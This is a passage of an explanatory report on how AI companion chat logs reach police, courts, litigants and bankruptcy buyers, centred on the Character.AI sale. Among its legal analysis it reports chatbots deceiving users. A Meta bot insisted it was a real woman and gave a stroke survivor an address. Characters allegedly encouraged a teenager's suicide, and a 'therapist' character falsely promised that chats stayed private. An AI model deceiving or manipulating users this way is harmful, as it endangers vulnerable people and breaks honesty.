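There is far less evidence about companion services. The clauses about authorities in Replika's and Character.AI's privacy policies don't cover how often police request data or how much the operator hands over. The figures for ChatGPT can't substitute for this information, because companion services have fewer users and more intimate chats.

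The criminal cases that Malkin collects involve general chatbots, with the partial exception of Snapchat's My AI, which appears among a user's friends in the messaging app. In Virginia, an 18-year-old who received a 25-year sentence for murder had asked My AI what would happen if he shot people who came onto his property "with hostile intent". Malkin doesn't explain how investigators got the message. The law would not stop them from using a companion log in the same way, and a jury could learn much more about motive from a log that records months of someone's moods and resentments.

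Police may also be able to ask more than one company. If an operator buys its character's replies from OpenAI, the operator has the account details and the full history, while OpenAI may hold recent requests. OpenAI might not know the user's name, so police would normally start with the operator. An operator that erased its logs after 30 days would have little to hand over, unless it had received a preservation request in time.

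### Demands from other countries

Companion users and operators are often in different countries, and a police force can't normally enforce its own court's order abroad. Police traditionally rely on a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which their government asks another to obtain the evidence through the other country's courts, a process that can take months.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad, so keeping chats on a server in Germany would not protect them from an American warrant. The act also allows agreements that let approved foreign governments send orders directly to US companies, and the United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. A British court could therefore order Character.AI, a Californian company, to produce a British user's chats without going through an American judge, provided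 the case involved a serious crime. The agreements don't let foreign police target Americans.

OpenAI handles police requests for European users' data differently. An Irish company provides ChatGPT in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its policy requires an order from an Irish judge before it gives data to Irish police. Police in other countries generally have to go through government channels, although the company may sometimes accept a foreign order directly.

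The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, is meant to speed this up by letting a court in one EU country send an order directly to a company's representative in another. The company has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can approve an order for basic subscriber details, but an order for content needs a judge's approval and, in most cases, must concern an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

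It is also unclear whether the regulation covers companion services. It applies to online services that let users communicate with each other, and to those that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. An operator could argue that its main product is conversation, not storage. A prosecutor would answer that a companion has little value if it remembers nothing, so storage is a defining part of the service.

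Companies can also bypass these procedures by reporting a user themselves. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act refers to American authorities, which may explain why OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts with its police, so some future warnings may not have to go through American authorities.

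## Chat logs as evidence in lawsuits

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Chats with an AI companion count as documents, so an opponent can obtain relevant ones without the warrant that police usually get before reading them.

### Message C in a divorce

Suppose the user who wrote message C is married, and their spouse files for divorce after hearing a rumour about Daniel Moreau. State rules differ in detail, but the spouse's lawyer would normally start by sending the user a written request for the chats.

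The request has to be relevant to the case. Every state allows divorce without proof of fault, so the affair may not affect whether the marriage ends. In some states it can still reduce or rule out alimony, and judges dividing property often consider money one spouse spent on a lover. A request for messages about Moreau would therefore be much easier to defend than one for the whole log, which includes message A, the sexual fantasy.

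If the user objects to handing over the messages, a judge decides. A user who loses has to log in and produce them, even though they are on the operator's server, because the user can retrieve them. The judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see the messages. The opposing lawyer can also question the user under oath about what they told the character.

Once a divorce is likely, the user has a legal duty to keep relevant messages. If the user then destroys evidence by deleting a Replika account, the judge could impose a penalty or assume that the missing chats were damaging. Someone who deleted the same messages a year earlier, when no case was expected, would normally face no penalty.

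If the spouse can show that the user probably hid or deleted messages, the judge may order a search of the user's phone. Because a full copy of a phone exposes so much, judges often have a neutral examiner make it and pass on only the relevant messages. The examiner might recover chats that the user thought were gone, such as the histories that Comeaux and colleagues found in Replika's crash logs. If the spouse instead logs in to the user's account without permission and reads the chats, that can be a crime, even within a marriage.

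In a lawsuit between spouses, one spouse's lawyer could subpoena the operator of a companion service for the other spouse's messages. If the Stored Communications Act covers companion services, which is unsettled, the operator can't disclose the messages without the user's consent, even in response to a subpoena. It might still have to disclose subscription payments and login times while the spouses are arguing over the messages.

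The judge would probably admit message C as evidence. The hearsay rule keeps out many statements made outside court, but it doesn't stop one side from using the other side's own words. The user could say that the message was fiction, which is believable on a companion service. The lawyer would then look for receipts or call Moreau as a witness. Moreau might learn of the log that way.

### Twelve cases in two years

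The Washington Post reviewed public court cases and found 12 from the past two years that cited chatbot conversations, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). TechSpot's examples include a civil suit by a teenager and the Palm Beach County stalking prosecution.

The review's count of twelve is a minimum because lawyers don't normally file everything they obtain in discovery, most civil cases settle, and courts often close family files to the public. The review therefore can't show how often lawyers ask for chats, and it doesn't separate companion services from general chatbots.

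The teenager, identified in court records as R.K.C., sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies denied this, and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In October 2024, he had told ChatGPT that his father expected him to get a million-dollar settlement and had asked him what would make him happy if the money didn't. R.K.C. wanted to know what his father meant.

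A defence lawyer could use that message to suggest that the family was suing for money, but it also reads like a worried father talking to an unhappy son. By late July 2026, R.K.C.'s lawyers had settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. They dropped the case against Meta, saying they were concerned about putting him through a long trial. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, said the ChatGPT messages did not affect the outcome. He also said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist, without realising that a defence expert might read them.

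R.K.C.'s chats were relevant because he was claiming compensation for harm to his mental health. He wasn't suing OpenAI, and nobody had accused him of a crime. A companion user's chats could become relevant in the same way if the user sued over a car crash and said that it had caused depression. In message B, the words "the depression again" would help the other driver argue that the user was depressed before the crash.

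### Heppner, Warner and privilege

Privilege lets people keep certain conversations out of court even when they are relevant. In the US, it covers conversations with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy, and many conversations between spouses. A promise of secrecy doesn't create privilege, so a close friend who swore never to tell can still have to testify. A companion character that plays a wife or a therapist is not a legal spouse or a licensed therapist.

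The best-known ruling on AI and privilege concerns Claude, a general-purpose chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning that prosecutors were targeting him. His lawyers had not suggested this, though he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home, and his lawyers claimed privilege over them.

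In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim that attorney-client privilege protected Heppner's chats with Claude. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this alone settled the matter. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. He thought whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, but noted that Claude disclaims giving it. Sending the reports to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

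Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this argument, holding that the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking and that Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative.

Rakoff announced his decision in court on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. Also on 10 February, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, protected a plaintiff's AI records in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner, who was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The defendants demanded all information about her use of AI in the lawsuit and argued that she had given up any protection by typing her work into ChatGPT.

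Patti disagreed. The law firm Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* explains that a person loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti considered ChatGPT a tool, not a person, even if the company has administrators in the background. He also feared that the defendants' rule would remove protection from almost all modern drafting, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*.

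The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) points out that Warner was representing herself, so not having a lawyer didn't count against her, and that the rulings mainly concerned different doctrines. Sharing confidential information with almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection is harder to lose.

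The judges disagree about whether typing into a chatbot counts as telling someone. Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper argue in a journal article, *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*, that it doesn't and that Rakoff got privilege wrong. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends him. Companion users would have trouble using McCormack and Klapper's argument, because a companion's appeal is that it seems like someone to talk to.

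Neither ruling would protect message C, because the user wasn't preparing a lawsuit or asking for legal advice. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* may have weakened Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but it limits government searches, so it doesn't apply to the spouse in a divorce. It also doesn't create a privilege.

### Could the therapist privilege cover companions?

The closest precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1996. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed Ricky Allen, and afterwards had about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker. Allen's family sued her and asked for the notes from those sessions. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, so the judge told the jury it could presume the notes were unfavourable to her, and the jury awarded the family $545,000. The Supreme Court held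 by seven votes to two that the notes were privileged.

Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that therapy works only if patients speak freely, and that they may not do so if a court could later read what they said. He thought a privilege protecting these conversations would deprive courts of little evidence, because without it many patients would never make the damaging statements at all. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege. He extended it to social workers partly because people who can't afford a psychiatrist often see a social worker instead. He refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence case by case, since patients have to know in advance whether what they say will be protected.

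Much of this could apply to companions. Some people who can't afford a therapist talk to an AI character about depression. Many respondents in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's poll had also told AI things they kept from other people. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should have protection like those with a doctor or lawyer, although his company would also benefit from having fewer logs to hand over in lawsuits.

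Stevens's claim about lost evidence is the hardest to apply to AI conversations. Many people in the same poll confided in AI without being sure of their privacy, so a privilege would keep courts from seeing messages that people already write without one. Users could become less willing to confide if more of them hear about cases like R.K.C.'s. The poll asked about privacy in general, so some respondents may never have thought about courts.

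Justice Antonin Scalia also objected, in his dissent in *Jaffee*, that people get comfort and advice from their mothers, yet the law has no mother-child privilege. A companion offered as a friend or lover is closer to that kind of confidant than to a therapist, because it has no professional training or duties and no licensing board can discipline it. Rakoff adopted a similar argument from law professor Ira Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege*, that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".

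Even under a full therapist-style privilege, patients who sue over their own mental health would usually lose at least some protection, so R.K.C. might have had to produce his chats anyway. The privilege would help the user in the divorce more, since people often discuss affairs in therapy.

A judge is unlikely to extend *Jaffee* to AI companions, because states have not agreed on a privilege for AI as all 50 had for psychotherapy by 1996. A legislature could create one, but it would have to decide who holds it. The patient holds the therapy privilege, and the patient's estate can usually waive it after the patient dies. If users held an AI privilege on the same terms, operators couldn't invoke it to withhold logs from a dead user's family. The privilege could still keep logs from the family of someone the user had killed.

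### Logs as evidence against the operator

Families suing over a death often depend on the chats. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with cognitive problems after a stroke, died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot he thought was a young woman living in New York. Browning (2026) recounts in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that, in the transcripts, the chatbot repeatedly told him "she" was real, invited him to her apartment and gave him an address. Without the transcripts, his family might have thought he had simply fallen.

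In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled a Florida suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. She alleged that a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* had encouraged him.

A user's family can often read the chats on the user's phone or through the account. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, tells families that many of them don't realise they can get a relative's logs. Edelson represents such families, so it has an interest in encouraging them. The firm also represents the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son allegedly killed her and himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. A victim's relatives may not have access to the killer's account and may have to get the logs from the company.

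A company's own records can matter as much as the conversations. In a suit over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine, Edelson alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages. Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. One complaint alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities about the attacker and that the managers closed the attacker's account instead, according to OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). According to O'Leary, reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. Moderation records and staff messages could help settle which version is right. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that thirty more people who were present at the shooting filed complaints in September.

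### Who can read the Tumbler Ridge logs

Evidence exchanged in discovery usually stays private, but the public can normally read what the parties file with the court. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to seal the attacker's chats. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the release of the documents on 8 December.

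Corley found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access, and noted that the media had already reported many of the messages. She let the parties withhold passages containing practical advice on weapons and explosives. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to remove "potential minor sexual content", because the case is partly about how ChatGPT answered someone who said she was a minor and allegedly asked for violent sexual fantasies.

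OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing. Corley added that more than a month had passed without anyone in British Columbia asserting a privacy interest. That reasoning would be harder on people in Daniel Moreau's position, who can't object to the release of a log they don't know exists.

She also held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This is narrower than a ruling that the Act doesn't apply, and another company might argue the point better. If other judges exclude chatbots from the Act, the spouse's lawyer in the divorce could demand any copy of message C that the operator still had, even if the user had deleted the message.

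Users' chats can also become evidence in lawsuits that don't involve those users. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, the publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. A judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He agreed that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order safeguarded users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

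### How deletion can protect operators

The publishers have since asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Deleting logs protects users from thieves and opposing lawyers, but it can also erase evidence against a company.

Suppose a user of an AI companion dies after six months of increasingly dark conversations, and the family's lawyer writes to the operator ten weeks later. If the operator erases messages after 30 days, it would have none left. It has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but it might not have known about the death before it erased the messages. If it had followed its normal schedule in good faith, a court would probably not punish it. The family would have to depend on whatever remained on the user's phone.

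An operator could reduce this problem by letting users download their conversations, or by keeping conversations that its self-harm filter flagged for longer than the rest. Longer storage would help some families, but it would also keep message B on the server long after the user's small talk has been deleted.

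## What happens to chat logs when the company is sold or goes bankrupt

When someone buys a companion service, its chat logs normally go with it, as Replika's and Character.AI's privacy policies allow. If the buyer acquires the company's shares, the same company still holds the logs, so no legal transfer takes place. If the buyer acquires only the app and its data, the old operator transfers the logs to the buyer. Neither deal normally needs court approval or new consent from US users, who may hear about it only when the privacy policy changes.

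A bankruptcy sale is more public, because a judge has to approve it and others can object. The best-documented case is Character.AI's, which was still undecided on 5 December 2026.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character Technologies wanted to sell or license nearly everything it owned. Only one of 28 potential buyers made an offer, which was unusable, and the company's banker blamed the lawsuits and regulatory trouble, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026).

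The company divided the sale into two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property, a deal that didn't appear to include users' personal data. The other part, left for another buyer, included the app, the brand, the models and the user accounts. For each part, the company could name a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum price for the auction and who usually gets a fee if outbid.

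On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia gave the court nine conditions for any buyer, including that it honour users' opt-outs. The company's draft contract, filed three weeks later, contained none of them, as Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected on 27 October, arguing that the judge could not approve any sale of customer data without a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on such sales. Character.AI had revised its privacy policy on 1 July, while it was apparently already looking for a buyer, and the Trustee wanted the company to put the earlier versions on record. The states backed the request two days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy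 Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), the company replied that the law did not require an ombudsman because its policy permitted the sale, but that it would accept one "under appropriate circumstances".

At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections to the auction rules, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). He encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. By 18 November, he had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Her remit covers user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information and AI-related assets, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). She has to file reports before the company can sell anything.

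Meanwhile, on 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app, one day after that firm was registered in Delaware. In a contract signed on 16 November, the firm agreed to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret because it said disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Shannon accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

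By then, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale, writing that it would cover the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The 21 million figure appears to come from Character.AI's own records, which Kentucky had cited in its lawsuit. If it is comparable with the company's total of about 163 million current and past users, US accounts make up about 13% of that total, and most of the people whose chats are for sale live in countries whose authorities have played little visible part in the case.

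The auction tripled the price. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. If the Smirks and Pangs deal fails, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app.

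Shannon is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. If he approves them, the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

The winning bid works out to about 20 cents per current or past user, and that also pays for the app, the brand and the models. A chat log can be worth far more to the user, as the $2,500 blackmail demand after the Ashley Madison breach suggests.

### What the contract does with the chats

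Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) describes the contract of 16 November. The contract's terms may have changed during the auction, but the article is the fullest public account of what the buyer wanted.

The buyer would complete the purchase only if the court approved the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Users count as third parties, so the transfer would not require the consent of someone who accepted Character.AI's terms in 2023 and stopped using it a month later.

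The court also had to find that the buyer is not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale. If a family discovered in 2027 that a character had encouraged their son to harm himself in 2025, they could not sue the new owner for what the character wrote, even though the new owner would hold the log. They could claim against the bankrupt company, but they would compete with its other creditors for whatever money was left. They could still demand the log from the new owner as evidence.

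Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent, its age checks, its treatment of minors and its dealings with attorneys general. Such assurances let a buyer withdraw, or sometimes claim compensation, if they turn out to be false. These ones lapse when the sale closes. Although they were not promises to users, their lapse still affects users, because a buyer who discovered in January that some consents were missing would have no claim under them, and so has less reason to check for missing consents.

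The contract also required the sale order to impose only duties the buyer had accepted, and the buyer had accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale. The attorneys general object that the new owner could ignore deletion requests or pass the data to a related company without telling anyone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America has warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

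Shannon can refuse to approve the sale unless the buyer accepts stricter terms. The buyer could then walk away, which is a serious threat when a company is running out of money. That threat is weaker than it was in November because there is a backup bidder.

Even a well-meaning buyer could end up with few people who know how the systems protecting the chats work. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, and the attorneys general noticed that the only employee Smirks and Pangs had to take on was the company's top lawyer.

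### How the Bankruptcy Code treats customer data

Two provisions of the Code matter here. Section 363(b)(1) governs the sale of a bankrupt company's property, and section 332 covers the ombudsman. A judge dealing with customer data has to work through these questions:

1. Is the company selling something outside its ordinary business? Selling the whole app plainly qualifies, so there must be notice, a hearing and court approval.
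2. Had the company given individuals a policy that prohibits transferring personally identifiable information to unaffiliated outsiders? If not, the special protection for customer data does not apply.
3. Was that policy in effect on the day the bankruptcy began? For Character.AI, this means the version of 1 July 2026.
4. Is the sale consistent with the policy? If it is, the company can sell the data without an ombudsman.
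5. If it is not, the US Trustee must appoint an ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The judge can then approve the sale after considering its circumstances and conditions, and after finding that nobody has shown it would break another law.

The ombudsman can inform the judge about the company's privacy policy, what customers stand to lose or gain, and alternatives that would do less harm. She can't veto the sale, and she must not disclose any personal information she sees.

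In Character.AI's case, the argument is mostly about whether the policy prohibits transfers. The "Business Transfers" clause allows the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The Trustee calls this ambiguous because disclosing data isn't the same as selling or transferring it. The attorneys general point to another line, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

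The company has the better reading of the clause, which covers the closing of a sale, when data normally changes hands. The line about not selling data is harder for the company to explain. In privacy policies, such lines usually concern advertising and data brokers, but few users would know that. Shannon's order for an ombudsman doesn't settle the point, since the company had already said it might consent to one.

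The question about the date also favours the company. People wrote most of the chats before July, under earlier versions of the policy, but promises that had expired by the day of the filing don't count under this part of the Code. Old promises matter more in consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long held that a company can't apply looser terms to data it already has without asking the people concerned.

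The final condition puts the burden on those who object to show that the sale is unlawful. The 42 attorneys general are trying to do so by arguing that state law bars the sale of sensitive chats and of chats that users wrote as minors.

The provision gives companies an odd incentive to reserve the right to sell their users' conversations. A company that did so could argue that it needs neither the ombudsman nor the harder hearing it would face if it had promised never to hand them over.

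### Whether a chat is "personally identifiable information"

The special protection covers only personally identifiable information, which the Code defines narrowly. The definition lists a customer's name, home address, email address, home telephone number, social security number and credit card number, if the customer supplied them to get a product or service for personal use. A birth date or place of birth counts if it is linked to one of those items. Any other information about an identified person also counts if disclosing it "will result in contacting or identifying" them.

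Applied to a companion service's records, the definition gives uneven results:

| Record | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address or card number from sign-up | Yes | On the list |
| Mobile number | Unclear | The list covers a number for reaching someone at home |
| IP address or device number, stored with an email address | Arguable | It could help someone identify or contact the user |
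| Message A, the sexual fantasy | Probably not | Nobody could find the user from it |
| Message B, on depression and HIV | Probably not | The same, although it is much more damaging than an email address |
| Message C, the affair | Not for Daniel Moreau's name | The list covers the customer's own name |
| A chat in which the user types their own email address | Probably, for the address | It is on the list, if the user supplied it "in connection with" getting the service |

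A user's lawyer could argue that a judge should consider the log as a whole. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley (2026) that months of detailed conversation can identify someone even without a name. But the Bankruptcy Code covers information that "will" identify a person, which is a stricter test than whether it could. A judge who read the Code literally would probably exclude most individual messages.

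This makes little difference when the company sells the chats along with the accounts, because the email addresses are covered and an ombudsman can review the whole sale. In Character.AI's case, Shannon's order also explicitly includes chat data in Thomson's remit.

The gap would matter if a bankrupt operator removed the names and email addresses and sold the text alone, perhaps to a company that wanted it for training. Messages A, B and C would then probably all fall outside the definition, even though a colleague could work out who had written message C. There is already demand for bankrupt companies' records as training data. Smalley reports that Google has offered $10 million for data on the employees of Spirit Airlines, a US airline that has closed. Employees are not customers, so the definition doesn't cover them either.

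### The case for the sale

Character.AI denies that it is selling chats to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep running the service, and that user information has to move with it so people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says that the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards, and that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer.

Continuity is a real benefit, since the characters would forget their users if the logs stayed behind.

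But the argument applies only to people who still use the service, and only about 7% of Character.AI's current and past users do so in a given month. Most of the rest gain nothing from a transfer of their old conversations. The company could move active accounts, ask everyone else whether they want theirs moved, and delete the chats of those who don't answer. Saubestre argues that a transfer should at least require users to opt in. Asking users would take time, though, and the buyer would get less data.

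The exclusion of minors is narrower than it sounds. The company has said that it will exclude "accounts of under-18 users". On a natural reading, that would not cover a user who joined at 16 in 2023, gave her true age and is now 19, although she wrote many of her messages as a child. The attorneys general want messages like these kept out of the sale. The exclusion could also miss children who gave a false birth date, unless the company's age checks caught them. The company hasn't said what it will do with the excluded data once it has sold the app and most of its staff have left for Disney.

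### The case against it

When testers from the Consumer Federation of America and another consumer group asked a character posing as a therapist about privacy, it replied, "Your privacy is my top priority", and said anything they shared would stay between the two of them. The states put this reply before the court. Character.AI could answer that a character's lines are fiction. That defence is reasonable for an obviously fictional character such as a vampire, but weak when someone asks an apparent therapist a factual question about their own data.

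Such a reply probably does not count as a company policy under section 363(b)(1), because the model made it up and the written policy allowed disclosures. It would be stronger evidence for a claim that the company had deceived its users.

Bryan Jones argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) that removing children's chats from the sale doesn't remove the models the company built with them. The states have asked the court to also exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models. These include a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo, over data collected from children under 13.

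Those orders are a useful precedent for the remedy, but they came after the FTC brought cases over how the companies collected the data. Kentucky's similar allegations against Character.AI are still unproven. The privacy risk from the model is smaller than the risk from the logs, since models seldom memorise a private chat. Jones's stronger argument is that if the company had no right to use children's chats, it shouldn't be able to sell what it made from them.

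Thomson could check some of this. Character.AI told the buyer that it has records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied, and she could compare them with the ages on the accounts. She may not have time, because the US Trustee appointed her 19 days before the hearing.

### Toysmart and 23andMe

Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, has described bankruptcy as a way to get out of privacy obligations "free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Two earlier cases suggest that this is too pessimistic, though in both the data was protected largely because of outside pressure.

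The online toy shop Toysmart had promised never to share customers' information with third parties, but when it failed in 2000, it advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued, then agreed to let the company sell the list with the whole website to a buyer in a related business who would follow the old policy. Many state attorneys general thought this too lenient, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve the terms before there was an actual buyer. In 2001, a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress added the ombudsman and the rules on customer data to the Bankruptcy Code in 2005, largely in response to the case, which helps explain why the definition fits a mailing list much better than a diary.

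The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy, like Character.AI's, allowed for a transfer in bankruptcy. The court still had the law professor Neil Richards appointed as ombudsman, and his report ran to more than 200 pages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). Richards recommended asking customers for separate consent, but the judge did not require it. In June 2025, the judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The non-profit agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. By then, about 1.9 million people had asked 23andMe to delete theirs.

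The 23andMe sale was easier to defend because customers knew who the buyer was, and the buyer had made its promises before the judge ruled. It was also paying about $20 per customer, a hundred times the winning bid for Character.AI per user, so it had more to lose if customers left. But the attorneys general had a stronger argument than they may have over chats, because some states specifically require consent before a company transfers genetic data. California and a few other states objected to the end, and the judge still overruled them.

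If Shannon follows the same approach, he will probably allow the chats to be transferred without fresh consent, but only to a buyer that has accepted binding rules. So far, Smirks and Pangs has made its commitments only through Character.AI's announcement, which is a much weaker guarantee than a court order. Without such an order, the states would have to rely on ordinary consumer protection law to hold the new owner to the old policy.

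Users can ask Character.AI for a copy of their data and delete their accounts before the ruling, as Bradbury (2026) explains in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*. Anyone who wants to keep their conversations should wait for the copy to arrive before deleting the account. Deletion leaves some copies behind, but it should keep most of the person's messages out of the live database that the buyer receives.

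### When a service closes without a buyer

Most companion services are much smaller than Character.AI, and when they fail there may be nothing worth selling. For example, the start-up New Computer announced in September 2025 that Dot, its AI friend app, would stop working on 5 October. Users had 30 days to request a copy of their data, including their conversations, from the settings page. It isn't publicly known whether or when New Computer erased its own copies.

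A company that closes without filing for bankruptcy avoids a court-supervised sale of its logs to a stranger, but no judge or ombudsman is involved, and often nobody is left to answer deletion requests. If the company stops paying for its servers, the cloud firm will normally delete the data eventually, but copies on an engineer's laptop or with a contractor could last much longer. The owners can also still sell the database privately months later, and users would have little chance of finding out.

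Section 351 of the US Bankruptcy Code protects patients' records when a bankrupt healthcare business can't afford to store them. The trustee must publish a notice, try to contact each patient, and give them a year to claim their files. Records that nobody claims, and that no federal agency will take, must then be destroyed so that no one can recover them. A companion service is not a healthcare business, so these rules don't apply to message B, even though a clinic's file on the same user might contain little more than the same two diagnoses.

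## Designs that keep chat logs unreadable to the operator

Character.AI can offer its users' conversations for sale because it stores them in a form it can read. An operator could instead build its service so that a buyer, thief or court would find much less on its servers. The options range from keeping names in a separate database to running the whole language model on the user's phone, and an operator can combine several of them.

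### Why messaging encryption doesn't carry over

A messaging company only has to deliver messages, whereas a companion's language model needs readable text to write an answer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers that handle iPhones' harder AI requests, says that complete end-to-end encryption was "not an option" for this reason.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer that only the user can unlock. Multi-party computation splits the work among several companies, so that none can read the text unless enough of them collude. Both work for small jobs such as generating a digital signature, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group. The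 reviewers expect that, for the foreseeable future, the model will have to process unencrypted text and users will have to trust the hardware maker.

### Keeping names apart from conversations

An operator can store email addresses and payments in one database and chats in another, with the chats labelled by random numbers. A table that only a few employees can open links the two. If Muah.ai had done this, a thief who copied only the prompts would not have known whom to blackmail. But the operator can still match names to chats at any time, so this gives users little protection against a warrant or a sale.

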